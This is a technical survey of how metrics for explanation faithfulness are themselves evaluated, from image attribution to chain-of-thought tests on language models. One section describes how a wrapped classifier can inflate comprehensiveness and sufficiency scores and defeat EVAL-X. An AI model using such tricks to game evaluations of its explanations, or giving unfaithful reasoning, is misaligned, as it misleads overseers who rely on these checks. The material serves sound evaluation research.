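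Hedström and colleagues checked their framework with two deliberately bad metrics, and each failed on at least one kind of noise. One of them, which always returned the same scores, got 1 on both slight-noise components and 0 on both disruptive ones, as it should. But the mean of those four numbers is 0.5, so this useless metric scored higher than faithfulness correlation, which got 0.480 on ImageNet. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST model tests, the pointing game got the same four numbers as the constant metric.

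A metric that returned random numbers would average 0.5 on three components and 1/3 on the ranking of three methods, for a combined score of 0.46. On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation scored 0.47 on the input test and 0.49 on the model test, barely better than random numbers. It did clearly better than random on the three smaller datasets, scoring between 0.53 and 0.56 with six explanation methods, where random numbers would get 0.42.

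Given these figures, the four components are more informative than their mean. The useful range for three methods is roughly 0.46 to 0.875, and a score near the bottom can come from a metric whose output never changes or from one whose output changes at random.

### Stable, reactive and wrong

A metric can also pass every part of the test without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric could return the model's confidence in its original prediction, plus a tiny fixed bonus that differs by explanation method, without using the explanation itself. Slight noise hardly changes the confidence, and the bonuses keep the ranking of methods fixed. Disruptive noise changes the predicted class, so confidence in the original class falls on almost every image. This metric would score about 0.875, far above pixel-flipping.

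The same effect may explain part of pixel-flipping's result. On the ImageNet model test, it got 1.000 for changing its scores after disruption. Pixel-flipping measures the area under a curve of the model's output, which changes whenever the model's confidence does, however good the explanation is.

Hedström and colleagues warn against misusing the scores. One reason to take this warning seriously for removal tests is that, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), widely used perturbation metrics measure a mixture of correctness, compactness and completeness. Such a metric could be reliable mainly because it detects compact explanations well.

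Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) show the problem with real metrics in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. They ran MetaQuantus on ten metrics and three datasets of satellite and aerial photographs, with 512 images for each test. Robustness metrics again scored highest, with 0.79 for the local Lipschitz estimate and 0.68 for average sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation typically changes when the input changes slightly. The two localisation metrics scored lowest, with 0.52 and 0.51. One type of land can fill an entire photograph, and every possible explanation then falls inside the marked area.

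Klotz and colleagues also scored random noise as if it were an explanation. On two of the three datasets, the noise beat all five real methods on average sensitivity, which had scored among the most reliable metrics in MetaQuantus. On random logit, which gives better scores to explanations that differ between classes, it beat them on all three. This does not make the two metrics useless, because neither was designed to measure faithfulness. But someone who chose metrics by their combined score alone could choose one that scores noise above real explanations. For this reason, the *User guidelines* of Quantus, the software library that supplies the metrics, recommend including a random explanation as a control.

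Hedström and colleagues also used the framework to test whether metrics in the same category measure the same thing. They correlated the four-number profiles of different metrics and found more similarity within categories than between them, though the correlations varied widely within each group. Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues had found little agreement among faithfulness metrics. These findings don't conflict, because two metrics can be equally resistant to noise and equally reactive and still rank Integrated Gradients and SHAP in opposite orders.

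### Choosing settings by reliability

Settings such as the replacement value usually have no target to tune against, but the combined score can serve as one. Hedström and colleagues tried 12 versions of faithfulness correlation on ImageNet, combining three replacement values (black, uniform noise and the mean) with four sizes for the random pixel sets. The mean with 102 pixels scored best, though all 12 scored similarly. Hedström and colleagues contrast this similarity with earlier findings that settings matter a great deal.

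The metric was close to random on ImageNet, so the 12 versions may have been similarly unreliable, and the best one may have scored highest by chance. The score also compares each version only with itself under noise. Two versions could both be perfectly consistent and still rank different explanation methods first, the kind of reversal that Picard and colleagues found.

Klotz and colleagues found larger differences for IROF, which removes whole image segments, on satellite images.

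| Removal order | Replacement value | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LeRF | Mean | 0.75 |
| MoRF | Mean | 0.64 |
| MoRF | Black | 0.61 |
| MoRF | Uniform noise | 0.58 |

They argue that LeRF suits these images because land types repeat across a scene. In one photograph that was mostly farmland, the model was still 98% confident after the top-ranked 10% of pixels were removed, and 64% confident after half were removed. Under MoRF, even a correct explanation therefore lowers the score only slowly. The argument is sensible, but Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector, which never uses the network, beat SHAP on CIFAR-10 under LeRF with the mean colour. This problem can't be detected from a reliability score.

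Other researchers have used the meta-consistency score to choose metrics. *CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (2024) picked its evaluation metrics to maximise this score. It had to replace random logit, the recommended randomisation metric, because its setup could not produce explanations for a randomly chosen other class.

### The Quality Gap Estimate

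As Edin and colleagues showed for AOPC, a raw score says little about how an explanation compares with the alternatives. A common remedy is to subtract the score of a random explanation, but a single random explanation may happen to be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the score of the reversed explanation instead:

$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e^{\text{inv}})$$

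$\Psi$ is any metric for which higher is better, and $e^{\text{inv}}$ is the explanation $e$ with its values reassigned in reverse order of importance. For example, the attribution (0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0) becomes (4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1), so the feature with the highest value now has the lowest. A result well above zero means the explanation is better than average, and a result near zero means its order is no better than a typical one. The calculation needs only two runs of the metric.

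With AOPC, the gap between an explanation's score and its reverse's score is close to symmetric relevance gain, the difference between LeRF and MoRF that Blücher and colleagues proposed. Edin and colleagues illustrated normalisation with two linear models, $f_1$ and $f_2$. For $f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$, the correct explanation has an AOPC of 0.90 and its reverse has 0.35, a gap of 0.55. The explanation that wrongly puts $x_4$ first scores 0.775 and its reverse 0.475, a gap of 0.30. The gap ranks these two explanations correctly. But the perfect explanation of $f_1$ has a gap of only 0.25 (0.75 minus 0.50), so gaps, like raw AOPC scores, are not comparable between models.

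In a linear model, the AOPC of an order and of its reverse always add up to the same total (1.25 here), so the gap between them ranks explanations exactly as AOPC does. This rule fails when features interact. Eiras-Franco and colleagues measured the effect by scoring every possible order of the features on two small tabular datasets, which meant 3,628,800 orders per input for the one with ten features. On that dataset, the gap ranked 85% of pairs of explanations the same way as AOPC. The conventional method needed more than six random explanations to match this. The gap reversed the other 15% of pairs, so it is a somewhat different metric from AOPC.

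On ImageNet, the advantage over a single random explanation was clear for attributions to large square patches but small for attributions to single pixels. There was almost no advantage for faithfulness correlation.

The gap raised pixel-flipping's combined score on MetaQuantus well above that of the version with one random explanation:

| Metric | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, reversed | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, reversed |
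|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.579 | 0.801 | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.568 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.619 |

The last two are localisation metrics, and their changes were not statistically significant. Pixel-flipping's score of 0.849 is close to the practical maximum of 0.875. Most of the gain came from scores falling more consistently after disruption. This is a real improvement because the subtraction removes anything that affects an explanation and its reverse equally, including the model's overall confidence. The confidence metric described above would have a gap of zero on every image, making its flaw obvious.

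### Adding an outside standard

Newer work tries to test metrics for more than their own stability. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) tests the reliability and validity of metrics that score explanations made of concepts, which are patterns inside a model that people can name. One of its reliability statistics, Cronbach's alpha, treats parts of a dataset as separate questions in an exam. If alpha is low, scoring more data should make the result steadier. In the theory behind alpha, a metric's "true score" is only the average it would give over endless repeats, so even a precise estimate of it does not establish validity.

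*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the 2026 paper whose new metric agreed moderately with faithfulness correlation and infidelity, uses a different standard. It turns an explanation into a predictor and checks how well that predictor reproduces the model's output on unseen data. It also measures how much of the model's behaviour any sum of separate feature effects could capture. Together, these measurements can distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no additive explanation could describe. MetaQuantus has no equivalent test. But the standard applies only to explanations that can generate predictions, and predicting a model's output well is only one meaning of faithfulness.

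## Testing whether a metric prefers the better explanation

MetaQuantus checks that a metric's scores respond sensibly to noise, not that the better of two explanations gets the better score. Testing that directly requires pairs of explanations where researchers already know which is better. They make these pairs by matching a real attribution with random numbers, with the output of an image filter that ignores the model, or with a deliberately damaged copy of the attribution.

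### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, started from a conflict between two metrics. On the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked LIME's attribution last of four. A metric that measures how many words must go before the predicted label changes ranked it first. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

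$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. A metric that is always right has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that picks at random and never ties has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

The definition requires pairs whose order is certain, which nobody has. Chan and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and use pairs in which $u$ is very likely to be the better explanation:

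$$D_\varepsilon(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid P(u \succ v) > 1 - \varepsilon)$$

They prove that this version differs from $D(F)$ by no more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is in the wrong order, and the metric picks $u$ in a share $D'$ of those. The measured value is then $(1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon D'$, which differs from $D$ by $\varepsilon(D' - D)$. Since $D$ and $D'$ both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, if 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order, a measured value of 75% means the true value is between 72% and 83%.

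To build a pair, Chan and colleagues pick a text and an attribution method at random. The method's attribution is $u$, and $v$ assigns each word a random number between 0 and 1. $u$ should nearly always be more faithful, because attribution methods use the model's gradients or its responses to altered inputs, while the random numbers contain no information about the model. Chan and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

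The assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, a random attribution can be good by chance, especially on short texts. In an 18-word sentence with one decisive word, a random attribution ranks that word in its top two about 11% of the time. Second, the attribution method can be poor, as KernelSHAP probably was in Klein and colleagues' benchmark. In either case, a perfect metric would score below 1 because some pairs are in the wrong order, which would look like a flaw in the metric.

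### The 2022 experiment on text classifiers

Chan and colleagues compared six metrics on three datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and AG News (news articles sorted by topic). They trained two classifiers on each dataset, the transformer BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN), and built 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. The real attributions came from LIME, word omission (occlusion applied to single words), plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The table gives averages over the three datasets, including the number of times each metric has to run the model for one explanation.

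| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in the score without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in the score with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between importance and the score as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | Correlation between importance and the effect of removing words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
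| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Decision flip, most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main reason to prefer them to monotonicity is that they take less computation. Monotonicity's diagnosticity was within sampling error of sufficiency's and was the highest of any metric in three of the six combinations, but it needs one run of the model per word, which came to 193 runs for an average IMDB review.

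The metric in the last row scores only 8.1% because it gives most pairs a tie, which counts against it, and not because it usually preferred random numbers. The ties occur because removing one word rarely changes the label. Diagnosticity therefore penalizes a metric both for choosing the wrong explanation and for failing to choose.

Even comprehensiveness failed to prefer the real attribution in about a quarter of the pairs, although the comparison should be easy. The experiment can't show how many of these failures come from the metric and how many come from lucky random numbers or poor attributions.

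### Later results on language models

A year later, the same kind of test gave much lower figures. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured diagnosticity on four text datasets with BERT and two related models. Comprehensiveness averaged 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349. Comprehensiveness also scored lower where the experiments overlap. For BERT, it scored 0.41 on SST and 0.42 on AG News, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

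The choice of attribution methods may explain part of the gap. Zhao and Aletras used two methods based on attention weights and three based on gradients or activations. They did not use LIME or word omission, which, like the metrics, remove words and record the model's response. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that LIME's similarity to removal metrics may skew evaluations. Zhao and Aletras also set negative drops to zero, so when removing each set of words makes the model more confident, both explanations score zero and tie. A diagnosticity below one half therefore does not prove that the metric preferred random numbers.

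Zhao and Aletras also looked at cases where the random attribution did as well as the real one. In a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, DeepLIFT's top 20% of words included the drug's name several times, along with repeated words such as "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied, and removing it lowered the score slightly more. On the two datasets with short texts, diagnosticity rose with the length of the selection and then fell, because a long random selection contains enough information to support the prediction.

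"Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency randomly zero out parts of each word's internal vector, in proportion to the word's attribution, instead of deleting whole words. Diagnosticity rose to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency, a clear improvement but still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that the soft metrics also have a flaw, using the large language model families Llama and Mistral. Under soft sufficiency, an attribution with larger values keeps more of the text, whether or not it picks the right words. On IMDB reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients kept 18 to 21. As a result, random attributions ranked second of eight methods.

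The paper corrects this by rescaling each attribution so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random attributions then had the worst average on soft sufficiency for both models. On soft comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept more than half of the words. The paper leaves open whether the models need that much context or the attributions put the top words in the wrong order.

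Chan and colleagues made the same comparison but assumed that the attributions were good, so they blamed the metric when random numbers scored better. The 2026 paper assumes that the corrected metric is reliable and questions the attributions instead. A comparison with random numbers can't test both assumptions at once.

Removal tests are also harder to use on large language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes source sentences and measures how well the model can still produce its original output. Random selections of sentences scored badly, as they should, but comprehensiveness had limited room to separate the methods because the models could write plausible text from memory. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to explanations that language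 models write.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tested nine real explanation methods alongside three dummy methods that ignore the model: a random map, a Sobel filter (which marks edges, like Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector) and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. They scored all twelve with 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness, on 2,000 images from each of ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

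No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly. Pixel flipping and selectivity, which removes patches instead of pixels, gave the random map a good rank on a ResNet-50. One version of monotonicity ranked the central spot best or worst depending on the dataset. On another network, VGG-16, the faithfulness metrics gave all the methods, including the dummies, nearly the same average rank.

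The random map probably does well on pixel flipping because it scatters black pixels across the whole photograph, which can make the network's score fall quickly even if most of the removed pixels were unimportant. A good attribution may instead remove one compact object and leave the rest of the image intact. Stassin and colleagues see a related pattern among real methods, where gradient-based maps with scattered pixels outperform smoother ones most of the time.

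A good rank for the central spot is weaker evidence against a metric than a good rank for random pixels. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a bright spot there may mark many of the pixels the network relies on.

Other kinds of metrics also ranked the dummies too highly. The local Lipschitz estimate, which had the highest MetaQuantus score on Klotz and colleagues' satellite images, ranked the Sobel filter among the best methods. Tests that randomise the model's weights give higher scores to explanations that change afterwards, and they tended to rank the random map well because it changes every time, whatever the weights are.

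### Explanations made worse on purpose

Adding noise to an explanation in steps, as in Barr and colleagues' shuffling test, gives a sequence of quality levels rather than the two levels from comparing a real explanation with a dummy. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to neural networks for images, time series and text. On images, they started with an explanation from an established method, replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise, and checked whether each metric ranked the six versions from least to most noisy.

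The F-Fidelity paper used this test to compare its metric with ROAR, Fidelity and R-Fidelity. Fidelity measures the drop in accuracy after removing the marked features. R-Fidelity removes only a random part of them, so the altered input stays closer to the original.

F-Fidelity trains the model once more on inputs with random parts missing, then never removes a larger share of an input than was missing in that training. Because the missing parts are random, this avoids the leak that Rong and colleagues found in ROAR.

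The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ordering and the known ordering for a ResNet. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. GradCAM marks coarse regions of an image, and SmoothGrad Squared is a variant of SmoothGrad.

| Starting explanation and images | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
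| SmoothGrad Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, ROAR ranked the six versions almost exactly backwards, with noise near the top and the intact explanation near the bottom. Even F-Fidelity recovered only part of the correct order. When the metrics kept only the marked features instead of removing them, all four recovered the correct order in every row. This suggests that GradCAM's explanations were informative enough for added noise to make them worse, and that the errors came from the removal test.

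On text, plain Fidelity was already almost perfect with an LSTM (an older type of language network) on two datasets. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to text models being less sensitive to missing words, and recommend the simpler metrics where that holds. Their own metric, F-Fidelity, scores explanations on a retrained copy of the model, so it may reward an explanation for matching the copy rather than the original. The degradation test does not measure this problem.

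A similar test on tabular data found faults in other metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* damages explanations by known amounts and checks which of six metrics detect the damage. Infidelity failed on explanations whose values had been permuted, and complexity and sparseness scored damaged explanations better than intact ones. The latter result is unsurprising, since damage can make an explanation simpler.

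### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

A metric can pass these tests and still be open to manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with almost no change to predictions and explanations on ordinary texts. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

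The attack works because both metrics run the model on texts with words missing, which don't look like normal documents. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise three kinds of input and wrapped it around the original classifier:

- If the text is ordinary, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns that output.
- If the text contains only the explanation for some label, the wrapper returns 100% confidence in that label.
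- If the text has the explanation removed, the wrapper returns 0% confidence in that label.

The table shows the effect on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. The combined score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, because lower sufficiency is better. The model's confidence on the full text cancels out, so the score equals its confidence on the explanation alone minus its confidence on the rest, and the maximum is 1.

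| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Combined, original | Combined, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words with the wrapper scored about twice as high on the combined measure as LIME without it. Wrapped LIME reached the maximum of 1.00 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Most scores fell short of the maximum because the detector made mistakes. On the film reviews, the detector was right 85% to 94% of the time.

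The wrapped model does lose confidence when those words are removed, so the metrics' scores are partly defensible if an explanation is a claim about what would happen without certain words. But with random explanations, the detector learns to react to the absence of an arbitrary tenth of the text, so the chosen words have no special role. Comparing the explanation with other random selections on the same wrapped model would probably show this.

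Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each explanation method, so each row for a wrapped model describes a different model. The attack is therefore most damaging to leaderboards where researchers submit a model and its explanations together. It matters less when a developer compares two explanation methods on one fixed model that nobody has tampered with, though strange inputs can still distort those scores by accident.

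One response is to train models on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, counting masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text in training. Such training helps against accidental distortion but is weaker against deliberate gaming, since Hsia and colleagues' detector also trains on masked text.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a pair of metrics that use a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked text. EVAL-X is meant to detect explanations that merely encode the prediction, for example by marking a full stop when the model predicts "positive" and a comma when it predicts "negative". The evaluator should predict poorly from such explanations, because a full stop is not evidence that a review is positive.

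Hsia and colleagues instead marked the words in each text that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. This method uses nothing about the model except its prediction. Given only ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full texts. The two scores were close enough that the encoding went undetected.

### What beating a random explanation shows

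A metric that often fails to separate good attributions from random numbers is a poor choice for comparing two good attributions, but a metric that passes this test may still compare good attributions poorly. For example, if a metric's score is an explanation's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and the metric picks a real attribution over a random one 75% of the time, it will pick the better of two real attributions only about 53% of the time when the gap in quality between them is a tenth as large.

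If the errors really are random, averaging over 1,000 inputs would let the same metric rank the two methods correctly about 98% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same method, which can arise when a metric works like one of the methods it scores. Chan and colleagues' error bound doesn't account for this problem either. It allows for pairs in the wrong order, but every pair in their test includes a random attribution, so the result provides little evidence about pairs of real attributions.

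Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both had diagnosticity scores of around 75% in the 2022 experiment, yet they ranked gradients and attention in opposite orders on most of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets. Diagnosticity therefore gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

A metric could score real attributions above random ones without running the model. Real attributions often concentrate on a few words, while the values in Chan and colleagues' random attributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a rule that always chose the more concentrated attribution could do well. Shuffling a real attribution's values among the words would make a better comparison, because only their positions change.

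Zheng and colleagues test metrics by adding noise to an explanation in steps. This is a harder test than using random numbers, but it still compares an explanation with worse copies of itself. Choosing between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is a different problem, because each may be wrong in its own way. To know which is better, researchers need a model whose workings they already understand, such as the linear regression that Chan and colleagues suggest for future tests.

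## Metrics for explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, either after the answer (a post-hoc explanation) or before it (a chain of thought). A chain of thought becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer. Neither kind assigns importance scores to input words, so metrics such as comprehensiveness and AOPC do not apply. Researchers instead change the explanation, the question or the model and see what happens to the answer. They can also edit a model so that they know which fact its answer depends on. This gives them pairs of sensible explanations where they know which is more faithful. Comparisons with random attributions don't provide such pairs.

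### What each test counts as faithful

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised four widely used tests and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight multiple-choice datasets. Each test was meant to rule out one way a chain of thought could be unfaithful, not to prove that it was faithful.

The truncation test cuts off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asks the model for its answer. If the answer is the same wherever the chain is cut, the model probably had its answer before writing the reasoning. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

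In the added-mistake test, a second model puts an error into one sentence of the reasoning and the original model continues from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer changed with the altered reasoning, so the model was using the reasoning it had written.

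Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to study accuracy. Replacing the chain of thought with dots ("filler tokens") did not improve accuracy over having no chain, so the extra computing time alone does not explain why chains help. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so its phrasing probably did not encode hidden information. Later researchers turned both tests into metrics by comparing the model's answers before and after the change.

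| Test | What researchers do | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain short | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the chain with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the chain and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Inserted words | Add a word to the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the word |
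| Planted hint | Add a hint towards one answer | The answer ignores the hint, or the explanation mentions it |
| CC-SHAP | Compare the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | The two patterns are similar |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget one reasoning step | The answer changes |

CC-SHAP comes from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer, then does the same for each word of the explanation and averages the results. Before averaging, it divides each set of contributions by the sum of their absolute values. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

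$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^{\text{ans}} \cdot c^{\text{expl}}}{\lVert c^{\text{ans}} \rVert \, \lVert c^{\text{expl}} \rVert}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If three input words contribute (0.8, 0.2, 0) to the answer and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to the explanation, the score is about 0.20, because the answer depended mostly on the first word and the explanation on the third.

The unlearning test changes the model's weights. It splits the chain of thought into steps, trains a copy of the model to make one step unlikely while limiting other changes, and has the copy answer the question without any chain. In the yes/no version, the chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to pass.

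### Diverging verdicts and self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For some of the tests, the table shows the percentage of explanations counted as faithful on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
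| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Planted hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Truncation | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Added mistake | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, behaves the same way in five faithfulness tests but gets opposite scores because the scoring rules differ. Its answers hardly change when hints are planted or its chain of thought is altered. It gets 100% on planted hints and paraphrasing, where a stable answer counts as faithful, and 0% on truncation, filler tokens and added mistakes, where a changed answer counts as faithful.

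With 100 examples, the sampling error is about five percentage points, too small to explain a range from 1% to 65% for Llama 2 7B. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task, the results of the existing tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time, while CC-SHAP's results hardly varied. The models were also weak at e-SNLI. Llama 2 7B got 32% right with a chain of thought, compared with 33% for guessing, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

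Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model. A model could produce an answer and an explanation that agree even though they came from separate mechanisms. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

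If they are right, the tests can disagree without contradicting each other, because each checks for a different fault, as Lanham and colleagues intended. A faithful explanation should pass them all, so the pass rate on one test is not a measure of faithfulness. But probably not every test checks a necessary condition. A model may accurately explain an easy calculation and still reach the same answer when half the explanation is deleted, and the truncation test would count that explanation as unfaithful.

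The choice of metric also affects applications. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two metrics to pick a model's most faithful explanations, then put those explanations into prompts as worked examples. The two metrics often led to different selections. Selecting by faithfulness raised accuracy slightly on average, but lowered it for some combinations of metric, task and model.

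### Two edited models with the same answer

Parcalabescu and Frank compared faithfulness tests with each other, but that cannot show which test is right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* introduces causal diagnosticity, which adapts Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity to written explanations. This method uses two edited versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons.

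For example, suppose the question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" One version has the edited fact that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The metric scores both explanations on the first version, $\bar{M}$, and causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs it gets right:

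$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{e},\,\tilde{e}) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{e}) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{e})\big]$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the faithful explanation, $\tilde{e}$ is the unfaithful one, and $Z$ is the set of pairs. The main experiments edit a model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and they use prepared explanations that mention the edited facts. There are four tasks:

- **Fact checking** uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
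- **Analogy** asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to ...". In one version Paris is still the capital of France, and in the other it is only a city there, but both should answer "France".
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
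- **Multi-step reasoning** asks, for example, whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven children or eleven, and the answer is "yes" either way.

The table gives the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B first, then Gemma 2 9B. Simulatability measures whether a second model predicts the answer better when it sees the explanation.

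| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
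| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Inserted words | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No metric scored significantly above the chance level of 0.5 in every case. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five, but its best score was only 0.61. On multi-step reasoning, no metric did significantly better than chance. That task has only 200 questions, so a metric needs a score of about 0.56 or 0.57 to be significantly above chance, and the test could miss a weak but real signal.

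Paraphrasing did better on a much larger model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The metric scored 0.94 on object counting and 0.75 on fact checking, but only 0.40 on analogy. The other metrics tested at that size did not improve consistently.

### Ties and failed edits

The scores near zero come from ties. Simulatability and the inserted-words test produce yes/no results, and both explanations usually get the same result. A tie counts as a failure, as it did in Chan and colleagues' experiment. Ties are almost certain on the inserted-words test because it adds a random word to the question, and neither prepared explanation is likely to mention that word.

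Every score rose when the metrics measured how much the model's probability for its answer changed instead of giving yes/no verdicts. On fact checking with Qwen, the score for filler tokens rose from 0.01 to 0.82 and the score for paraphrasing from 0.28 to 0.56. A metric that nearly always tied would score about 0.5 if each tie counted as half a success.

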